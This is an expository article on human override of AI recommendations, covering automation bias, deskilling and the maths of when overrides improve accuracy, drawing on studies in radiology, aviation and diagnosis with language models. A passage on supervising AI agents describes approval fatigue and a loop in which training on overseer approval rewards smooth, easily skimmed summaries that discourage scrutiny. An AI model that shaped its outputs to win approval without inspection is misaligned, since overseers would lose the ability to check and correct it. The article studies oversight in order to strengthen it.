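# Human Override of AI Recommendations and the Case for Keeping Analytic Skills

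## What is a human override, and why does AI safety depend on it?

A human override is a person's decision to depart from a machine's recommendation. It requires decision support, in which a system recommends, ranks, flags or summarises while a person keeps the formal decision. Doctors, pilots, case workers and intelligence analysts increasingly work with such systems, and employers and regulators count on these professionals to catch wrong recommendations. Psychologists have doubted since at least the early 1980s that people can do this reliably, partly because someone who has stopped doing a job may lack the skill to check the machine that now does it.

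Breast screening gives an example of human override. Some radiologists in Germany's screening programme use software that tags mammograms "normal" when it rates them as highly unsuspicious. The radiologist can agree and move on, or look further. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 sites that used the software between July 2021 and February 2023. Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one of two radiologists used it, 154,891 had images tagged "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading the tagged images and 30 seconds reading those the software left unclassified, though the tagged images were presumably easier, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged cases to a consensus conference, which settles doubtful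 readings. The conference recalled 1,905 of these women for more tests, and 20 of them had cancer.

It is unclear whether the overrides were worth the extra recalls. Radiologists found cancer in 20 women whom the tag alone would have dismissed, but they also recalled nearly 1,900 who did not have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no human had read the tagged images, detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%. These counts are an imperfect measure of overrides. Often only one of the two radiologists used the software, so some of the 8,032 referrals came from a reader who never saw the tag and so could not have overridden it. The 20 cancers also exclude any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

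Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how radiologists respond when an AI result is wrong. The radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first alone and then three times with "AI results" that the experimenters had made up. These results labelled four X-rays of patients with lung cancer "Normal". Reading alone, the radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings of these four. With the false label, they failed to ask in 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. The analysis included only five readers, so each percentage is an estimate from 20 readings, with wide margins (21.5% to 46.9% for the highest). But the study compared the same radiologists on the same X-rays, and they had asked for a follow-up scan in nearly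 all of these cancer cases when reading alone.

### The vocabulary

An override is a departure from a machine's recommendation, and it is correct if the recommendation was wrong and needless if it was right. A person who simply distrusts the machine will make many overrides of both kinds. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants.

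The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as Bernstein's readers did. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes the same error in nuclear safety review, where a reviewer takes the absence of a warning as evidence of safety even if the system could never have detected the fault. The error can occur with or without an explicit all-clear. Participants in the four mammogram-search experiments of *The message matters* missed more cancers when the software displayed "No Recall", and also when it flagged only suspected cancers and showed nothing for the image in front of them. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial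 fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to drugs the patient did not need.

People do not always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as first reader than with a colleague (80.8% against 85.0%), mostly because the AI raised more false alarms.

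Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the machine, and deskilling is a lasting fall in unaided performance caused by reduced practice. Deskilling is easily confused with automation bias, but the two call for different remedies. Lost skill probably does not explain the errors of Bernstein's radiologists, because they worked with the made-up AI in only three sessions. A false label misled them on X-rays they had nearly always judged correctly in an earlier session without the label.

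### What a correct override requires

To override correctly, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, have evidence or knowledge that does not come from the machine, and have the time, confidence and authority to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a slightly different list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is a real ability to change the outcome, for example through a stop button that works or a veto that someone heeds. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention.

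Analytic skill contributes mostly to knowledge. An experienced physician is more likely to recognise that a suggested diagnosis does not fit. Sterz and colleagues list domain expertise as an aid to epistemic access and sometimes to causal power, but not to self-control or intentions. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, but it seems right. Expertise does not keep a person alert through a dull shift. It also does not supply missing data, so a case worker who sees a risk score but none of the file behind it can make little use of expertise.

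Analytic skill does even less to give people the power to act. If they have only a few seconds to intervene, even excellent analysts may not get through the evidence. Skill may give someone the confidence to disagree, but the employer decides the consequences of disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an organisation that demands a written report after every override. People who doubt they could justify an override in writing may let a bad output stand. Bernstein and colleagues found a hint of this. When readers believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's record, they followed false "Abnormal" labels in 86.0% of readings, against 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. The difference was in the same direction for false "Normal" labels (33.0% against 26.7%) but could easily be due to chance. Readers in an experiment also don't face the risk of a lawsuit.

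### The reviewer as safeguard

In many deployments the human reviewer is the safeguard, so this is a matter of safety as well as workplace efficiency. Sterz and colleagues cite Green's survey of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Chatbot makers tell users to check the answers.

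How much protection a reviewer adds depends on whether the reviewer's misses are independent of the machine's. The share of problems that slip past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{machine misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{machine misses}).$$

The temptation is to fill in the last term with the person's unaided miss rate. Bernstein's experiment shows what that does. The made-up AI missed 4 of 45 cancers, or 89 in a thousand. At the unaided rate of 2.7%, two or three of those 89 would get past the radiologist as well. At the rates the experimenters measured with the false label in view, 18 to 29 would. The experimenters chose the machine's error rate, so the thousand patients are only an illustration, but a safety case that assumed independence would here be wrong by a factor of about eight to twelve. (The machine may still be worth having: the same readers did better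 with it whenever its label was right.)

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat automation bias as a safety problem because it erodes the user's ability to control the system. CSET, their policy institute at Georgetown University, concluded from three case studies that a "human-in-the-loop", a person with a part in the system's operation, cannot prevent all accidents or errors. That conclusion is modest, and the harder question is whether the human check gets worse the longer people rely on the machine.

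### Bainbridge's argument and its return

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that safety depends on human override in *Ironies of Automation*, with chemical plants and flight decks in mind. She argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

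Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in few moves. After a long spell of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, and then cannot tell whether the odd readings come from a fault or from the clumsy correction. Diagnosis also suffers, because people readily recall only the knowledge they use often. They acquire that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator summoned by an alarm also lacks a current picture of the plant, whereas manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Yet operators take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators,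 which later generations could not be expected to have.

Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the owners installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than the operator, who therefore cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how it can be good enough to judge the result. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". She recommended a period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also noted that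 the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience.

Bainbridge's five-page essay relies on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, and not all of its points apply to decision support. Fine control of gain and timing matters to a pilot but hardly at all to a radiologist, while the points about recall and feedback apply to both. The "impossible task" argument is much weaker where a person can do the whole job independently at human speed, as a radiologist reading the same image can, or knows something the system does not. It is strongest where output arrives faster than anyone can examine it.

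People are usually in that position when they supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to these supervisors, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent asks its user for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests ("approval fatigue"). To answer properly, the user would have to follow the plan, the steps so far and the likely consequences through a stream of text and actions too long and fast to review. The user ends up almost as passive as Bainbridge's operator, though from having too much to do rather than too little. Because users no longer do the underlying work, experts lose practice in seeking out evidence, and beginners may never acquire the skill.

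AI systems add a step that Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Developers often train them on human feedback, which can count an overseer's approval as a sign of success. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary reads smoothly. Training on such approvals favours smooth, confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. This happens whenever overseers approve plans without checking them carefully, even if nobody intends it.

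The loop is plausible, but even Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. Much of the evidence on skill in their position paper comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. The evidence on supervising agents is early and relies partly on self-reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to think agents put a heavier load on users, but it does not establish that skill declines. They respond more convincingly to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, arguing that users rarely study explanations in depth and that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reader on the machine's answer.

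In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. They hold that autonomy rests on competence, the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself. Automation bias undermines it by discouraging people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The report is much more cautious about whether fading skills could weaken human oversight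 across critical sectors, which it lists among possibilities that remain "highly speculative".

### The case for keeping the skill, as claims to test

The argument for keeping analytic skills depends on several claims, each of which could be false independently of the others. The first is that skilled people catch more machine errors. To test this, researchers can measure people's unaided performance, show everyone the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, and count both correct and needless overrides. Some evidence suggests the claim is true. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut correct mammogram ratings to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones. But years of experience are only a proxy for skill, and even the very experienced radiologists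 were wrong more than half the time in these cases.

The second claim is that routine use of AI erodes the skill. Testing this requires measuring people's unaided performance before and after a period of AI use, ideally with a comparison group that did not use AI. The best-known figures so far come from doctors who perform colonoscopies. Worse performance while using AI would not support the claim, because automation bias alone could cause it.

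The third claim is that people can keep the skill without giving up too much, for instance through a practice floor, which is a required minimum of recent practice without automation. That practice takes time, and the unaided work may be worse than the aided work it replaces, so the benefit of catching more errors later has to outweigh both losses. If the first claim is false, retained skill may still be useful when the system is down, but it does little to improve overrides. If the second is false, ordinary work with the machine preserves the skill and a practice floor is unnecessary.

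Advocates in intelligence work and elsewhere also expect structured analytic techniques and red teams to strengthen the check on a recommendation. A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst set out assumptions, evidence and alternatives. A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan, judgment or system from an opposing point of view. This claim about method and the claims about skill could each be true without the other. A procedure can send a mediocre analyst back to evidence that a gifted one would have skipped, but an analyst who fills in every step from the machine's own summary adds no independent evidence.

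## When does overriding a machine improve the result?

An employer who counts overrides learns little about whether they help. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and a reviewer overrides 100. Accuracy rises from 90% to 100% if those were the 100 wrong recommendations, but falls to 80% if they were all right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Testing for that impact requires finding out which recommendations were right.

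Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, so that anyone who departs from a wrong answer lands on the right one. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the person overrides. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

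| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Right result: $a(1-f)$ | Accepted error: $(1-a)(1-h)$ |
| **Person overrides it** | Needless override: $af$ | Correct override: $(1-a)h$ |

The final decision is right when the person follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, so

$$\text{joint accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)h.$$

Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply *a*. The reviewer adds $(1-a)h$ by catching errors and takes away $af$ by spoiling right recommendations. The pair therefore beats the machine alone only if

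$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is right, which are 9 to 1 for a machine with 90% accuracy and 49 to 1 at 98%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same condition in terms of counts: correct overrides must outnumber needless ones. (How often real pairs manage this is the subject of a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.)

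Consider a reviewer who catches 60% of the machine's errors and overrides 5% of its right recommendations. That sounds like a useful person to have around, and next to a 90% machine it is. Next to a 98% machine the same reviewer does harm:

| *a* | *h* | *f* | Correct overrides per 1,000 | Needless overrides per 1,000 | *h/f* | Ratio needed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | 12 | 9 | 0.915 |
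| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 49 | 12 | 49 | 0.943 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 12 | 9.8 | 60 | 49 | 0.982 |

The better machine gets 980 of every thousand recommendations right, so the reviewer has only 20 errors to catch and many more chances to override a right answer. As a result, the reviewer now lowers accuracy by nearly four percentage points compared with the machine working alone. An employer who doesn't make that comparison could easily miss the problem, because joint accuracy still rises from 0.915 to 0.943 when the new machine arrives. If the reviewer cuts needless overrides to 1% of right recommendations and still catches 60% of errors, the pair is again slightly more accurate than the machine alone.

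Anyone whose override rate is more than twice the machine's error rate must do worse than the machine, since even a person who caught every error would make more needless overrides than correct ones. For a machine that is 90% accurate, the limit is 20% of cases, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. For one that is 98% accurate, the limit is 4%, which the reviewer in the middle row exceeds by overriding 6.1%.

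Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated these shares for earlier experiments. In one by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw fixed explanations corrected its errors in 4.1% of all decisions and overrode its right answers in 10.0%. They therefore overrode about 13% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones, which is no better than chance. In one of Schoeffer's own experiments, participants without explanations overrode half of the wrong recommendations and a third of the right ones. They were not good at telling the two apart, but because the AI was right only 57.1% of the time, their overrides still raised accuracy to 59.5%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same override rates would have lowered accuracy to 65%.

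Small studies can mislead because a person may outperform a machine by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a machine that is right on seven of ten cases and a person who follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, and overrides the other three. That person beats the machine 18.3% of the time.

### Skill and suspicion

People can raise *h* by distrusting everything, but this also raises *f*. Signal-detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates a person's ability to tell cases apart from their general readiness to react. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

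The usual model supposes that each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but the impressions overlap. They form two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong recommendations and one for right ones, and the reviewer overrides whenever an impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

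$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where *z(p)* is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. A person who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations has a d′ of zero. For the reviewer with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.90. When *f* falls to 0.01, d′ rises to about 2.58.

Greater suspicion changes a reviewer's threshold for overriding the machine but not their d′. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 becomes warier and catches 80% of errors instead of 60%. On this model, *f*, the share of correct recommendations they wrongly override, rises from 5% to about 14.5%. Joint accuracy with the 90% machine falls from 0.915 to 0.849, below the machine's own 0.90. A manager who tracked only caught errors would record an improvement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that accuracy and agreement measures in research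 on AI assistance do not show whether a design has shifted people's threshold.

In this model, a reviewer also needs more skill to improve on a more accurate machine. To catch 60% of errors and still beat the machine, a reviewer needs a d′ above 1.75 when the machine is right 90% of the time and above 2.50 when it is right 98% of the time. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 can still improve on the 98% machine by overriding only when almost certain. The best threshold gives a joint accuracy of about 0.981, a gain of roughly one decision in a thousand, but misses 17 of the machine's 20 errors per 1,000 decisions. In theory, anyone with a d′ above zero can find some threshold that helps a little, but this relies on the far tails of the bell curves, where data are scarce, and few people would call such a reviewer a safeguard.

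Measuring d′ gets harder as machines improve, because errors become rarer. If a machine is right 98% of the time, an employer must check a thousand cases to see about 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches 12 of them might have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. If the reviewer catches all of them or none, *z* is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding a half to the count and one to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. Instead of waiting for errors, an employer can introduce them deliberately. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests that organisations could make an AI's output better or worse and watch whether people's reliance on it changes.

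### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight. If an accepted error costs *k* times as much as a needless override, the condition becomes

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{k(1-a)}.$$

With a 98% machine and *k* = 10, the required ratio falls from 49 to 4.9. The reviewer with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05 has a ratio of 12, well above that requirement. If a needless override counts as one unit of loss and an accepted error as 10, the total loss per thousand cases is 200 units for the machine alone (20 accepted errors) and 129 for the machine with the reviewer (8 accepted errors and 49 needless overrides). Ignoring the reviewer's time, this reviewer improves the result whenever an accepted error is more than about four times as bad as a needless override.

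The value of *k* depends on what the software recommends. When it labels a mammogram normal, an accepted error is a missed cancer and a needless override is an unnecessary recall. When it flags a cancer, an accepted error is an unnecessary recall and a needless override is a missed cancer. A hospital should therefore work out the condition separately for each kind of recommendation. The German screening programme recalled about 94 women without cancer for every cancer it found in a mammogram tagged "normal". If all of those recalls count as overrides, which is only roughly true, they were worthwhile as long as finding one of these cancers is worth more than 94 unnecessary recalls and the extra reading time. The formula can't determine how many unnecessary recalls finding a cancer is worth.

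### Where the simple model fails

With more than two possible answers, an override can replace one error with another. A doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis of pneumonia may still settle on the wrong disease. If a share *r* of correct overrides end in the right answer, joint accuracy becomes $a(1-f) + (1-a)hr$. The reviewer who scored 0.915 with the 90% machine needs *r* above 0.75 to beat the machine alone, and scores 0.885 if only half the replacements are right. This matters less where an override leads to a closer look, such as a consensus conference, instead of a final answer. A needless override then takes some effort and may cause a delay.

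The worked example also kept *h* and *f* fixed as the machine improved, but both would probably change in practice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. Someone who trusts a better machine more will make fewer needless overrides but also miss more errors. The machine's remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

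A person who tends to make the same mistakes as the machine adds little, however careful the review. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such overlap in ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The study used the answers of people working without AI to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. Automation bias cannot explain this, because the tie-breakers never saw the AI's answers. The cases the AI got wrong seem to have been hard for people as well.

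Whether overriding a machine helps also depends on the kind of error it makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If all the errors are random, people do best by always following a machine that is more accurate than they are and never following one that is less accurate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a formal treatment by Sorkin and Woods (1985) of a human and an automated monitor whose evidence is partly correlated.

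### How experiments measure appropriate reliance

Researchers usually study these questions under the name "appropriate reliance", commonly defined as following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which records over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), whose rates are 1 − *h* and *f* respectively. Eight of the 22 studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure measures whether people were right to agree or switch. Twenty studies used laypeople or crowd workers, so the results are a weak guide to how a radiologist or an intelligence analyst would behave.

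Schemmer and colleagues object to the traditional measures because a person who "follows" right advice may simply have had the same answer already. They ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They discard the cases where the advice matches the first answer and calculate two ratios from the rest:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

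$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review take this approach. Two others use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer to assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

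Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios in an online experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

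Participants without highlights mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. They rejected 71.9% of wrong advice (the RSR) and 70.4% of right advice that contradicted them (an RAIR of 29.6%). The d′ calculated from these two rates is only about 0.04. With the highlights it is about 0.23, which is still very low. Schemmer and colleagues read the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rejection rates make that hard to believe. Without the matching RAIR, an RSR can't distinguish an ability to recognise wrong advice from a reluctance to change answers.

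People did somewhat better in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. When the AI contradicted them, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. But the AI was right in more of these disagreements than it was wrong (21% of all cases against 13%), so to break even they had to reject wrong advice at about 1.6 times the rate they rejected right advice, and their ratio was 1.2. On these averages, they would have done better by switching to the AI's answer every time. Results varied between datasets, and in some of them people with AI advice beat the AI alone.

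RAIR and RSR are awkward measures for studying analytic skill because RSR includes wrong advice only where the person had already found the right answer. It therefore leaves out the most obvious way that skill could help, which is finding that answer. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, the people in their data overrode about 45% of all wrong recommendations and 18% of all right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.8, nearly double the figure for disagreements alone. A study of whether skilled people catch more errors should report d′ both for all recommendations and for disagreements alone.

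Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation may also change what they do, since people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Many workplaces instead show the recommendation from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which participants classified everyday images. Participants followed the AI's advice less often when they answered before seeing it than when it appeared from the start, and their final answers were less accurate.

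Appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was enough to raise the overall score. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, and the paper warns against concluding that they had learned to tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lowered relative self-reliance (RSR), as would happen if people had simply become more willing to accept advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates failing to tell cases apart from relying on the AI too much or too little. It compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who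 must follow the AI equally often but chooses the best cases for it. The gap between them is the loss from failing to tell cases apart, and any further shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

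## Why do people accept wrong recommendations, and what reduces it?

In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA asked whether people who miss a machine's errors would have missed the same things without the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one with the same design. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention, and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the map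 and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Since both groups faced the same events on the same displays, general inattention cannot explain the difference. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have caught each mistake by checking the map or gauges.

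The aid still helped overall. Across all 100 events, students with it gave 88.7 correct responses and students without it gave 83.7. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. In terms of the four-cell table, the aided students corrected 47% of the aid's errors and responded wrongly to 5.6% of its correct directives (some of these were presumably slips), for a net gain of less than one event in 100 over always following it. If they had handled the aid's 12 errors as well as the unaided students handled the same events, they would have scored about 95.

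Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. At several points the automation failed to carry out an instruction about altitude, heading or radio frequency and gave no warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. No pilots flew without the automation for comparison, so it may not have caused all the misses. Nearly all the pilots also shut down an engine when a message falsely warned of a fire, although the other engine indicators stayed normal. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember other signs of trouble that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere report of having checked may therefore be unreliable.

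### Effort, attention, anchoring and trust

Checking takes effort, and it usually finds nothing. Suppose a check costs *c* and finds an error, if there is one, with probability *q*, and that an accepted error costs *L*. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-a)\,q\,L > c.$$

When a machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, the expected benefit of checking a recommendation falls to a fifth of what it was. A sensible person with limited time will therefore check a good machine less and accept some of its errors, so accepted errors alone do not prove automation bias.

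Skitka's students do seem to have been biased. They followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives, even though they could check them by glancing at infallible gauges on another part of the screen. They did this despite underestimating the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%.

Attention may explain more of this than any deliberate saving of effort. In what became the standard review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that people shift their attention away from a task once a machine handles it, especially when other tasks compete for it. They found the effect in both experts and novices and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Skitka's results fit this account only partly. If the aid had let students shift attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better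 than students without the aid, but they did not. They also found the session just as difficult.

AI prompts can also direct people's attention within a single task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the results can't be used to predict performance in a clinic, but they suggest that readers search an image less well when the AI marks nothing or marks the wrong place.

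Anchoring, the pull of the first figure or answer a person meets, works differently, because it can affect someone who does look at the evidence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They judged half of the images under time pressure. A common measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice,

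$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimate influenced pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and that its influence was stronger under time pressure. One way to measure this influence is to divide how far a person moves toward the advice by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has moved half the distance, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. This ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so the study used a related statistical model instead.

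Giving advice almost as much weight as one's own judgment can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. The pathologists' estimates also improved overall with the AI. The harm came from giving weight to bad advice. Pathologists abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one after seeing inaccurate AI guidance at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The 7% is similar to the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties. It probably includes some cases in which the pathologist would have changed their mind anyway, since no pathologist made a second estimate without the AI.

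People also learn to trust an aid that is usually right. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were correct in all of the first ten cases, to make the supposed AI credible before it began to err. Every radiologist went through this phase, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed. In Skitka's questionnaires, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors), while those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more (0.44 and 0.66). The students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

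*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of rejecting plausible advice when one is unsure.

### Wrong advice from language models

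A language model can offer a fluent answer to almost any question, including questions where the user has no independent way to check the answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of what physicians do when such answers are wrong. They described the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. One group received unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

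Physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the group with unaltered advice, which scored 84.9%. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' top-choice diagnosis. If the 14-point gap came entirely from the three altered cases, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those cases.

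Both groups in the trial had AI, one with bad advice and the other with good advice, although AI-Rx presents the gap between them as the effect of exposure to AI. Part of the gap may therefore reflect help that the group with bad advice never received. Measuring how far the errors pushed physicians below their unaided level would have required a third group working without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial also had no untrained physicians. It shows that physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether they would have done even worse without it.

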